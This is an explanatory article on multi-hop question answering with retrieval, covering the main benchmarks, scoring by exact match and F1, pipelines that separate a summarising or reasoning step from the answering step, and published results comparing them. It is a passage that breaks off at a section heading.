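# Multi-hop question answering with retrieval: separating the reasoning step from the answering step, and how each fails

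## What is a multi-hop question, and why split reasoning from answering?

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires combining two or more facts in order, usually from different documents. Each hop finds one fact needed for the next hop or the final answer. A single-hop question needs only one passage. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example: when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born? To answer it, one must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, and then look up his birthday. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that must be identified before the next fact can be looked up.

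Researchers count hops differently. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate texts that the reasoning needs, not the inference steps. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, draw the question as a graph in which each node is a hop and each arrow links a step to a later one that depends on it. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion "somewhat abstract" and note that datasets differ a good deal as a result. The counts agree for a plain chain, but they can differ when one text supplies two facts or when the question ends in a calculation, as in the following example, which is invented, including the names.

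How old was the founder of the firm that built the Ardell Bridge on the day it opened?

- Passage 1: Corran Steel built the Ardell Bridge, which opened on 12 March 1931.
- Passage 2: Ilse Maren founded Corran Steel.
- Passage 3: Ilse Maren was born on 4 September 1874.
- Passage 4: A later chairman of Corran Steel was born on 2 May 1881.

The answer is 56. Subtracting the years gives 57, but Maren's birthday falls in September and the bridge opened in March, so she had not yet turned 57. The question takes three hops, one for each of the first three passages, followed by a subtraction, which is not a hop. The opening date doesn't need its own hop because it comes with the builder's name. Corran Steel and Ilse Maren are both bridge entities. The first three passages are the gold evidence, meaning the passages a benchmark labels as needed for the answer. Passage 4 is a distractor, which looks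 relevant but is not needed. A system that mistook the chairman for the founder would answer 49, which is also a plausible age.

Most current systems for such questions use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the term for models that combine the knowledge stored in a language model's parameters with an external collection of text. In the basic form, a search program called a retriever picks a fixed number of passages, typically paragraph-sized, and a language model receives them with the question and writes the answer. One search is often not enough for a multi-hop question. A search on the words of the Ardell question should find passage 1 easily but may miss passage 3, which mentions neither the bridge nor the firm. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*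 (2026) describes retrieval as a sequence in which each query may depend on what earlier hops found, so a mistake at one hop can spoil the hops after it.

### The three standard benchmarks

Nearly all the controlled evidence on this subject comes from three question sets drawn from Wikipedia, and how they were built affects what a score means.

To build HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues started from the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A link between two articles usually marks a relation between their subjects, so they showed crowd workers pairs of linked paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both. The workers also marked the sentences that supported their answer. Comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", used pairs from 42 hand-made lists of similar entities instead. The dataset has 112,779 questions,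 most of them with two hops. In the "distractor" version of the test, the system gets the two gold paragraphs shuffled among eight others, which were retrieved by a word-matching search on the question. In the harder "full wiki" version, it must search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

Yang and colleagues classified 100 HotpotQA test and development questions by hand and judged that 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. Later work found a larger problem. A question can in principle need two paragraphs but contain a clue that lets a reader skip one of the steps. Trivedi and colleagues cite a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. It can be answered without identifying Kurt Vonnegut, because the ten paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel.

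Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, tried to close such gaps by generating questions from templates. Their benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, combines Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples of subject, property and object. Two triples that share an entity make a chain. For example, Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land* and Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment, so the question is who founded the film's distributor. Of the 192,606 questions, 86,979 are "compositional" questions like this one, and 57,989 are comparisons, such as which of two people was born first. Another 40,160 combine the two types, such as which of two films has the older director, and need four gold paragraphs instead of two. The remaining 7,478 are "inference" questions, which express a chain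 as a single relationship, such as "maternal grandfather" for a mother's father. *ConRAG* (2026) points out that such a question contains no hint of the bridge.

Ho and colleagues then tested a single-hop model, built on the language model BERT, on both benchmarks. Its F1 score (explained below) was 64.6 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on theirs. The lower score is an improvement, but it is still high for a model not designed to chain facts, and 31.2% of the answers in their dataset are yes or no, which a guesser gets right half the time.

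MuSiQue has the strictest construction. Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to one was a named entity mentioned in the other. For example, answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. They then trained models to answer the later question of each pair with the bridge entity blanked out, and discarded the pair if the models still succeeded. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed this filter. Crowd workers wrote the final wording of the 24,814 questions, which have two to four hops and come with 20 paragraphs each. The distractors are gold paragraphs for other questions, which makes them harder to spot.

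A simple calculation motivates this filter. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, so that chaining through k hops succeeds with probability at most p^k. Suppose it can also guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r. At p = 0.8 and four hops, chaining succeeds at most about 41% of the time, so a shortcut with r = 0.5 beats it. A benchmark favors chaining over the shortcut only when r is smaller than p^k, which is harder to achieve with longer chains.

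| Benchmark | Questions | Origin of the questions | Gold paragraphs among all supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (2018) | 112,779 | Crowd workers, from pairs of paragraphs | 2 among 10 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) | 192,606 | Templates filled from Wikidata | 2 or 4 among 10 |
| MuSiQue (2021) | 24,814 | Single-hop questions joined together | 2 to 4 among 20 |

All three have short reference answers, and two measures from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier single-paragraph benchmark, have become the usual way to score them. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are out of the way. Token F1 measures the overlap in words. Take the reference "Barack Obama" and the output "President Barack Obama". Two of the three output words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3; both reference words are in the output,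 so recall is 1. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

The same output gets an exact match score of 0, although readers would accept the answer as correct. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score against any of them counts. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions, often on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Reasoning and answering as two steps

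A model that answers the Ardell question has two rather different jobs. It must find the chain in the passages and do the subtraction, and it must print "56" and nothing else. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, separate the two jobs in a notation which, slightly simplified, runs:

r ~ p(r | q, C)

a ~ p(a | q, C', r)

Here q is the question, C is the set of passages available during reasoning, and r is the text that the reasoning step produces. This text may be a summary, meaning the facts taken from the passages and the conclusion drawn from them, or a reasoning trace, the model's own written thinking. The short final answer is a, and C' is whatever set of passages the answering step receives. The notation p( | ) means a probability distribution over texts given what is to the right of the bar, and ~ means "drawn from", since a language model samples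 its text and may write something different next time. *STEPER* (2025) uses the same order, conditioning the reasoning on the question and passages, and the answer on the question, passages and reasoning.

C' can equal C, so that the answering step sees every passage again, or it can be a smaller selection or empty. The pipeline in *BRIEF-Pro* (2025) leaves it empty. One model is told to summarize the documents "with respect to the question", and a second model, the reader, receives that summary in place of the passages and is told to give only the answer. The two steps can run in one request, as a continuation in which the model goes on from its own thinking to the answer, or in two, with a separate answer call that includes r in its input.

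Written this way, the chance of a given answer is a sum over all the summaries the first step might produce, each weighted by its probability:

p(a | q, C, C') = Σ p(r | q, C) × p(a | q, C', r)

Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning step writes a correct summary 80% of the time, and that the answering step gives a correct answer 95% of the time when the summary is correct and 10% of the time when it is wrong. The pipeline is then right in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78% of cases. If the answering step always answered correctly from a correct summary, this would rise to 82%. Raising the reasoning step's accuracy from 80% to 90% instead would bring it to 86.5%.

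### The case for splitting

One reason to split reasoning from answering is that the answering step has less to read, since distractors do harm even when all the gold evidence is present. In *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) describe a HotpotQA question about the lead character of the sitcom *Get Smart*. A model that received the needed paragraphs scattered among distractors answered "Agent 99". A matched model that received the same paragraphs moved to the front gave the correct answer, "Maxwell Smart". On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored an F1 of 0.581 when given the full set of paragraphs and 0.747 when given only the gold ones. They trained a separate copy of the model on each form of input and picked the gold paragraphs using the benchmark's own annotations, so the difference is an upper limit on how much good filtering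 could help.

*LIR3AG* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) got part of that gain without the annotations. One model discards irrelevant passages and puts the rest in the order the reasoning needs, labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and a second model answers from that list. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model and its thinking mode off, F1 rose by between 6.2% and 22.5% across benchmarks, enough to pass the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking on, and the system wrote on average 98% fewer output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The only baselines were plain RAG and answering without passages. Since the second model saw passages in a better order but no summary, the result supports filtering and ordering more than summarising.

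A summary also gives a person or another program something to check. If a system prints only "57" for the Ardell question, the error could be anywhere. If its summary reads "Ilse Maren founded Corran Steel; she was born in 1874; the bridge opened in 1931; 1931 − 1874 = 57", the error is easy to see, and each fact can be checked against a passage. This works best when C' is empty, because the passages can then influence the answer only through the summary. An answering step that also receives the passages may use something the summary omits. Even with C' empty, the answer may still draw on the model's stored knowledge.

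Finally, a developer can change one part without changing the other. *RECON* (2025), a search system with a built-in summariser, trains a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate summaries by the larger GPT-4o-mini, then keeps it fixed while a different model learns to search and answer. *RECON* acknowledges that the small model inherits GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

### The case against

Facts can be lost at every hand-over. In RECON's own manual check of 100 summaries, 14 had lost information that could in principle harm the answer. Those summaries were for Natural Questions, a single-hop dataset. Multi-hop summaries have more facts to keep, so the loss there is probably at least as large. Even small omissions can matter. The faulty Ardell summary above kept every name and year but left out the days and months, so an answering step that relied on it could not tell whether the answer was 56 or 57.

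Compressing retrieved passages can also introduce unsupported claims. *EffComp* (2026) used three small commercial models as judges to measure how often compressed passages from HotpotQA contained material that the originals did not support. The rates were 34% for CompAct and 53% for the abstractive version of RECOMP, two methods that rewrite passages in new words. EffComp's own method had the lowest rate, 25%, which is still high for a method that only deletes text. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from the paper that introduced the winning method, and small judge models make errors.

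Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the worry into a theorem. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M any message made from C, such as a summary. Write I(Y; X) for the mutual information between Y and X, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

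I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Anyone who has C could write the message M themselves and then apply whatever rule the answering step uses. The best possible guesser with C is therefore wrong no more often than the best possible guesser with M.

The theorem covers an answering step that sees only the summary. If the answering step also receives the passages, C' equals C and no information is lost, but the answering step has no less to read. The theorem also assumes an ideal guesser, whereas language models overlook facts in long inputs. Tran and Kiela allow for this by supposing that a model works from a degraded version of C, in which case the inequality no longer determines whether the summary is worse. For the argument to hold in practice, *PACE* (2026) requires a fixed total budget of reasoning tokens and a single model whose reasoning does not deteriorate as its context grows.

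In Tran and Kiela's tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B on four-hop MuSiQue questions, a chain of calls that passed messages along clearly outperformed a single call only when they masked 70% of the context's tokens or replaced them with random ones. When they added distractor sentences instead, the single call stayed ahead. Their chain split up the reasoning itself, which is a more drastic change than handing one summary to one answering step, so the result is stronger evidence against splitting in general than against the two-step design.

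A model that thinks before it answers has a reasoning step and an answering step even in a single call, and it can also lose a correct answer between them. Tran and Kiela looked at 72 questions that Gemini-2.5-Flash got wrong in one call and right in the chain. In 9 of them, the correct answer appeared in the single call's thinking but not in its final line. The chain lost a correct answer in the same way on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single call got right.

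## How does such a pipeline work, step by step?

In this example, a pipeline searches a collection that contains the four Ardell passages and thousands of others. It searches twice and writes a summary after each search.

The first query is simply the question: "How old was the founder of the firm that built the Ardell Bridge on the day it opened?" Suppose the search returns passage 1, passage 2 and an unrelated passage about another bridge. A language model receives the question and these three passages and writes a first summary:

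> Corran Steel built the Ardell Bridge, which opened on 12 March 1931. Ilse Maren founded Corran Steel. Her date of birth is missing.

In the next call the model sees the question and this summary, but no passages, and writes a follow-up query:

> When was Ilse Maren, founder of Corran Steel, born?

The second search returns passage 3. It also returns passage 4, since the query contains the firm's name and asks about a birth. The model receives the question, the first summary and the new passages, and writes a second summary:

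> Ilse Maren was born on 4 September 1874. The bridge opened on 12 March 1931, before her birthday that year, so she was 56.

A last call receives the question and the two summaries and writes the short answer:

> 56

That makes two searches and four model calls. No single call included both passages 1 and 3, and the opening date reached the subtraction only through the first summary.

The example also depended on some luck, because the first search could easily have missed passage 2, which shares almost no words with the question. The second search would then have been for the founder of Corran Steel, and it would have found passages 2 and 4 but probably not passage 3, which never mentions the firm. The only birth date retrieved would have been the chairman's. Two searches can answer a three-hop question only if one of them retrieves two links of the chain.

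### A published program with these steps

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this pipeline on HotpotQA to test GEPA, a method for improving prompts. In GEPA, a language model reads records of a system's runs, along with feedback on them, and rewrites the system's instructions. For the test, they adapted HoVerMultiHop, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia using up to three searches, two model calls that write queries and two that write summaries. They changed the last query-writing call to answer the question instead, which left two searches and four model calls.

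| Module | Receives | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| summarize1 | Question, passages from the first search | First summary |
| create_query_hop2 | Question, first summary | Query for the second search |
| summarize2 | Question, first summary (in a field named "context"), passages from the second search | Second summary |
| final_answer | Question, both summaries | Short answer |

The same model makes all four calls. Each call starts from a one-line prompt that only names its input and output fields, such as "Given the fields `question`, `passages`, produce the fields `summary`."

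One sample question is "Simone Benedetti plays for a team that currently competes in which Serie?" With GPT-4.1 Mini, the first summary gave the footballer's team as Virtus Entella and recorded that the passages did not include its division. The follow-up query was about which Serie Virtus Entella competes in. In a recorded run of the same question with Qwen3-8B, the second search returned seven passages, including the one about the club, and the second summary contained the answer, Serie B, which the final call only had to copy.

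The program always runs both searches, even when the first is enough. Another sample question is whether *Machaeranthera* and *Prumnopitys* are both plants. The first summary already contained the answer, and the second repeated it in nearly the same words.

Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026) reused the program in *AgentGrad*, another method for improving prompts. With GPT-5-mini, their method rewrote the prompts for the first summary and the final answer and kept the original one-line prompts for the other two steps. Under the new prompt for the first summary, the model must give the supporting text from each passage with the passage's number, then judge whether the needed fact is there. If it isn't, the model must name the entity to look up next and propose at least three search phrases.

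### A short history

The two-step pattern is older than these programs. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) prompted a model twice. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The second contained the question, the model's reasoning, and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completed with its answer. They used no retrieval, so C and C' were both empty.

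Two methods from 2023 applied the idea to retrieved text. *RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi) put a small model called a compressor between the retriever and the answering model. One version of the compressor picked sentences out of the passages, and the other, trained to imitate a large commercial model, wrote a summary. Either could return nothing if the passages were useless. *Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues) had the model write a short note on each passage, judging whether it was relevant, before it answered. The model wrote the notes and the answer in a single call.

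Later designs differ from these mainly in what form the summary takes, when the system writes it, what the answering step receives, and how that step runs.

### The form of the summary

The same evidence can take quite different forms. Here is how the Ardell passages might look in each of them.

| Form | The Ardell evidence in that form |
|---|---|
| Reading notes | Passage 1 gives the builder and the opening date. Passage 2 names the founder. Passage 3 gives her birth date. Passage 4 is about a later chairman and is not relevant. |
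| Digest | Corran Steel, which Ilse Maren (born 4 September 1874) founded, built the Ardell Bridge, opened on 12 March 1931. |
| Quoted sentences | "Ilse Maren founded Corran Steel." (passage 2) "Ilse Maren was born on 4 September 1874." (passage 3) And so on. |
| Fact triples | ⟨Ardell Bridge, builder, Corran Steel⟩, ⟨Ardell Bridge, opening date, 12 March 1931⟩, ⟨Corran Steel, founder, Ilse Maren⟩, ⟨Ilse Maren, date of birth, 4 September 1874⟩ |
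| Ordered passages | Step 1: the text of passage 1. Step 2: the text of passage 2. Step 3: the text of passage 3. |

The notes in this example record what each passage is about but leave out some of the facts, so an answering step given only those notes could not work out the age. The other four forms include all the facts needed to work it out, but not the age itself.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *BRIEF*, trained a compressor to write digests. The hard part was obtaining good digests to train on. They first had a model split each document into atomic propositions, which are short statements that each express one fact and make sense on their own. A sentence beginning "She was born in" becomes "Ilse Maren was born in". They then looked for the propositions that help with a question. A proposition s counts as helpful if a language model gives the correct answer y a higher probability when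 it sees s along with the question x than when it sees x alone:

log p(y | x, s) > log p(y | x)

This test would work badly on a whole multi-hop question, because the fact that Ilse Maren founded Corran Steel does little by itself to make the answer "56" more likely. BRIEF therefore splits the question into single-hop questions, such as "Who founded Corran Steel?" and "When was Ilse Maren born?", and looks for the most helpful propositions for each. It discards the example if any single-hop question has no helpful proposition, or if the propositions do not all come from different documents. Otherwise, it joins the propositions end to end to form the target summary.

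These targets average about 22 words for two-hop HotpotQA questions and 48 for four-hop MuSiQue questions. Asking a model to merge the propositions into smoother prose brought no further improvement. The compressor is a 770-million-parameter version of T5, an older language model from Google. At run time it reads the question and the retrieved documents and writes the digest. The answering model can be any existing model and needs no training.

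Such a digest contains facts but no conclusion. For the Ardell question, the answering model would still have to connect the firm to its founder and do the subtraction. In the GEPA program, the second summary can already contain the answer, as it did for Virtus Entella. The answering step may therefore involve a lot of reasoning in one design and almost none in another, which matters when tracing the source of an error.

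The system in *TRACE the Evidence* (Fang, Meng and Macdonald, 2024) breaks documents down into triples, like those in Wikidata, and builds a chain from them.

1. A language model reads each document separately and writes triples that connect the subject of its title to people, places and dates in the text. It does not see the question at this point, so a developer could process a whole collection in advance.
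2. A ranking model compares the question, together with any triples already in the chain, to every available triple and keeps the closest matches.
3. The language model sees those matches as a multiple-choice list and outputs a single letter. The chosen triple joins the chain.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model picks option A, "no need for additional triples", or the chain reaches its maximum length.

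After the chain gains the triple naming Ilse Maren as founder, the list for the Ardell question might offer her date of birth as option B and the chairman's as option C. The program uses the probabilities the model assigns to the letters to follow several promising chains at once (beam search), so one poor choice need not ruin the result. Because the model only picks letters, it cannot make up a new fact while building the chain. But it may have written a false triple in step 1, and no later step checks the triples against the documents.

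The LIR3AG system of Chen and colleagues sends whole passages to the next step. In their main experiments, GPT-4o-mini filtered and ordered these passages. They chose this design after studying how Qwen3 reasons with its thinking mode on, using GPT-4o-mini to classify its reasoning on 500 HotpotQA questions. In 58.8% of the responses, Qwen3 reasoned directly from the retrieved passages. In 39.0%, it also used its own knowledge to fill gaps or settle conflicts, usually because the passages were irrelevant, and this tended to produce long, repetitive reasoning. LIR3AG imitates the direct reasoning and tries to make the use of outside knowledge unnecessary by removing irrelevant passages beforehand.

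The sorting step also keeps the answering model's input short. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from one to ten, the input to the step that builds the list grew from 353 tokens to 1,284. On MultiHop-RAG, another multi-hop benchmark, the answering model's input grew only from 437 tokens to 482.

### When to summarise

BRIEF, TRACE and LIR3AG retrieve once and summarise once. This takes little compute, and a BRIEF-style pipeline needs only two model calls per question, one of them to a small model. But the summary can contain only what that one search found, so if passage 3 is missing, no digest or chain of triples built from the other passages can supply the founder's birth date.

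The alternative is to summarise after every search, so that each summary can guide the next query. The GEPA program does so with a fixed number of searches. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, let the number vary. Their system builds on large reasoning models, which write a long chain of thinking before they answer, and it runs searches in the middle of that thinking:

1. When the model needs a fact, it writes a search query between two special markers.
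2. The program detects the closing marker, pauses the model and runs the search.
3. The same model, in a separate generation, receives the retrieved pages, the query and the reasoning so far. It first writes an analysis of the pages and then a short extract of the useful facts.
4. The program inserts only the extract into the paused reasoning, and the model continues from there.

Li, Dong and colleagues call the third step Reason-in-Documents. They added it because long pages full of irrelevant text interrupt the line of reasoning, and because they believed that heavy training on reasoning had made these models worse at reading long documents. With this design, the Ardell question could take three searches, for the builder, the founder and the birth date. Each extra search adds another round of reading and condensing.

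*Retrieve, Summarize, Plan* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes ReSP, which also summarises after every search but does so outside the model's thinking. Its summariser collects evidence for the original question and separately records an answer to the smaller question behind the current search. Another module reads both records and either stops or writes the next small question. For Ardell, the first record would grow to hold the opening date and the founder's birth date, while the second would show that "Who built the bridge?" and "Who founded Corran Steel?" already have answers. The second record is meant to keep the system from planning the same search again.

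### What the answering step receives

In BRIEF, ReSP and the GEPA program, the answering step receives the question and the summaries but no passages, so C' is empty. C' is also empty in Search-o1, where the model continues from its own thinking to the answer, because only extracts from the retrieved pages enter that thinking.

Fang and colleagues built two versions of TRACE that differ on this point. TRACE-Triple gives the answering model the chain of triples and nothing else from the documents. TRACE-Doc uses the chain only to choose and order documents. Each triple counts as one vote for the document it came from, and the answering model receives every document with at least one vote, ordered by number of votes. In the Ardell example, TRACE-Doc would give the answering model passages 1, 2 and 3 in full, without the chain. An error in the wording of a triple would then do less harm, provided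 the triple still pointed to the right document.

A third option is to supply both the summary and the passages. This ordinarily happens when a reasoning model reads passages, thinks and then answers, since the passages are still in its context.

The prompt determines how much the answering step should draw on the model's own knowledge, and the two prompt-improving methods arrived at opposite rules for the same program. GEPA's answering prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini describes the summaries as "primary but not sole evidence" and instructs the model to correct a doubtful date from its own knowledge. AgentGrad's prompt for GPT-5-mini allows only facts from the summaries and requires the output "insufficient information" if they conflict or fall short. One of GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B contains both rules, forbidding outside knowledge but also requiring the model to fill gaps with domain knowledge.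 If the second Ardell summary lacked the founder's birth date, the model should refuse to answer under AgentGrad's rule but could guess under GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Continuation or a separate answer call

An answering step that receives a reasoning trace can run as a continuation or as a separate answer call, both of which Li and colleagues define.

Li, Shi and Li wanted to combine a stored trace with different sets of passages, so they had to recreate continuation artificially. They rebuilt the original reasoning prompt with the question and the chosen passages, put the stored trace in the block reserved for the model's thinking, closed that block and let the model write a short answer.

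A separate answer call puts the trace into a new request with thinking mode off. The user message asks for a short answer, then gives the question, the trace and the passages, in that order. The trace's wording is unchanged, but the model now receives it as user input.

| | Continuation | Separate answer call |
|---|---|---|
| Order of inputs | Question, passages, trace | Question, trace, passages |
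| Place of the trace | The model's own thinking block | The user's message |
| Instruction | The original reasoning prompt | A new request for a short answer |
| Last thing before the answer | The end of the trace | The passages |

A continuation and a separate call both fit the expression p(a | q, C', r), because the notation lists what the answering step receives but not the order. For the Ardell question, a continuation would have the words "so she was 56" immediately before the answer. A separate call would have the passages there instead, and the model could work out the age again from the two dates in them. A separate call doesn't have to use this order, and Li, Shi and Li also tested one with the passages before the trace.

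How the program closes the thinking block depends on the model. For the four Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B that answered by continuation, the prompt asked for numbered steps followed by an answer between tags, so the program appended the trace, a tag to end the thinking and a tag to open the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b writes its thinking and its answer in separate channels, so the program closed the first and opened the second. Gemma4-E4B, a small model from Google, started reasoning again when its thinking block was empty, so Li, Shi and Li excluded those questions from its continuation comparisons.

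Most of the systems above use separate calls, and Search-o1 is the exception.

| System | What the reasoning step hands on | When | What the answering step receives with the question | Answering step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIEF | Digest of propositions | Once | Digest | Separate call |
| TRACE-Triple | Chain of triples | Once | Triples | Separate call |
| TRACE-Doc | Choice of documents | Once | Chosen documents | Separate call |
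| LIR3AG | Ordered passages | Once | Ordered passages | Separate call |
| GEPA program | Two summaries | After each of two searches | Both summaries | Separate call |
| ReSP | Two running records | After every search | Both records | Separate call |
| Search-o1 | Thinking with extracts inserted | After every search | The thinking so far | Continuation |

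## Does separating the two steps give more correct answers?

Reasoning before answering clearly helps on multi-hop questions. Moving the answer into a second call barely changes accuracy in the best-controlled tests, and giving the answering step a summary instead of the passages usually produces fewer correct answers. Many published pipelines beat their baselines by much more than these differences, but most of them also search more often, write more text or use a stronger model for part of the work.

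The Ardell question shows how the comparisons differ. One test compares a model that can write out the chain from bridge to firm to founder with one that must give the age immediately. Another has the model write the chain in both conditions, and varies whether the same call or a new one gives the answer, "56". A third uses two calls in both conditions, and varies whether the answering step reads the passages themselves or a summary of them.

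Scores are comparable only within a single study. In Li and colleagues' comparison of continuation with a separate answer call, Qwen3-32B reasoned over ten paragraphs that included the gold ones and reached an F1 of 70.7 on HotpotQA. It reached only 50.1 in Chen and colleagues' tests, where a search had to find the gold paragraphs. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that combine reasoning with search, therefore avoids pooling scores across models, retrievers and collections. It relies on ablations, which remove or change one part of a system and keep the rest the same.

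### Reasoning or answering at once

Li and colleagues had each model write a reasoning trace from the full set of paragraphs, then varied what the answering step received. In the condition without a trace, they used a short placeholder instead. The scores below are exact match on 2,000 questions per benchmark, except for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They queried this larger model in October 2026 on 1,205 questions, all from HotpotQA.

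| Model | HotpotQA: passages only | Trace only | Both | MuSiQue: passages only | Trace only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 | 37.6 | 50.9 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 50.6 | 53.2 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.4 | 49.8 | 53.2 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.3 | 56.2 | 61.8 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 38.5 |
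| Gemma4-E4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 21.8 | 31.7 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.4 | 63.7 | 62.5 | – | – | – |

Adding the trace to the passages helped every model. The six smaller ones gained 4.4 to 9.6 points on HotpotQA and 9.8 to 15.5 on MuSiQue, where the chains are longer and the distractors harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 5.1 points on HotpotQA. The size of the gain depends on what replaces the trace when it is removed. With an empty field instead of the placeholder, Qwen3-4B's HotpotQA score without the trace fell by about another 4 points, so part of the measured benefit may come from models answering badly when their prompt has a gap in it.

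Chen and colleagues instead compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, using plain RAG on four benchmarks. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is for LIR3AG, their pipeline that filters and orders the passages first.

| Set-up | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 40.3 | 48.9 | 61.1 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 44.5 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 37.9 |
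| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 45.2 | 50.3 | 66.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 50.1 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 41.0 |
| LIR3AG with Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 52.1 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 46.4 |

Thinking raised the 8B model's score by 14 points on MuSiQue but by almost nothing on MultiHop-RAG, where it slightly lowered the scores of the 14B and 32B models. Chen and colleagues suspect that MultiHop-RAG's paragraphs are already arranged for multi-hop reasoning, and that extra thinking therefore only leads the model away from a direct answer.

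LIR3AG beat the 32B model with thinking on by about 2 points on three benchmarks and by 5.4 on MuSiQue. Besides the 98% cut in output tokens, it took 58.6% less time than Qwen3-8B with thinking on. However, the input token counts include only the text that reaches the answering model, not the passages the filtering model reads first.

Much of the advantage depends on that filtering model, GPT-4o-mini. When Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for filtering instead, F1 on MuSiQue dropped from 46.4 to 34.4, below the 37.9 that the same 8B model reached by thinking over the retrieved passages. Even Qwen3-32B as the filter raised the score only to 37.1. On MultiHop-RAG, the version with Qwen3-8B in both roles kept a small lead, 63.4 against 61.3. Another ablation suggests that GPT-4o-mini supplied some facts from its own knowledge. With the search removed, LIR3AG still scored 29.3 on MuSiQue, more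 than Qwen3-8B scored with plain RAG and no thinking. The result shows that a small model can answer well after a stronger one has prepared the evidence, but it is much weaker evidence that dividing the work helps when one model does all of it.

### One call or two

The cleanest test of a second call used gpt-oss-20b. Li and colleagues gave it the same stored traces and the same passages under continuation, the single-call case, and under a separate answer call. The approximate exact match scores on 2,000 questions per benchmark were:

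| Benchmark | Answering step | With trace | Without trace | Gain from trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Continuation | 54 | 46 | 7.7 |
| HotpotQA | Separate call | 56 | 45 | 10.8 |
| MuSiQue | Continuation | 37 | 20 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | Separate call | 38 | 20 | 18.4 |

The scores with a trace are calculated from the number of questions each set-up got wrong, for example 917 with continuation and 885 with a separate call on HotpotQA. The scores without a trace are those scores minus the measured gain.

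With the trace in place, the separate call led by 1.6 points on HotpotQA and by 0.9 on MuSiQue. Its gain from the trace on HotpotQA was 3 points larger, but about half of that difference comes from its lower score without a trace, which doesn't matter when the pipeline is run normally.

Li and colleagues also compared the two set-ups on selected questions where the stored trace already stated the answer that the passages supported. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. For gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B, the separate call scored the same as the continuation or at most 1.9 points lower. For Qwen3-14B, the separate call scored higher, at 93.7% against 87.1% on HotpotQA and 93.7% against 90.2% on MuSiQue. But Qwen3-14B's continuation used a plain-text prompt with answer tags, while its separate call used the model's chat format and a differently worded request,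 so the prompt may explain some of the gap.

Prompts can greatly affect such comparisons. GEPA improved its HotpotQA program by changing only the instructions. A researcher who tunes the prompts of a new pipeline but leaves a one-line prompt on the single-call baseline can therefore easily credit the pipeline's design for a gain that came from better wording.

Tran and Kiela's chain of calls clearly beat a single call only on badly damaged input, which is consistent with the results for gpt-oss-20b. A second call also uses more tokens, because it has to read the question, the trace and usually the passages again. The two set-ups behave very differently when the trace and the passages disagree, but such disagreement is rare if nothing changes between reasoning and answering.

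### A summary or the passages

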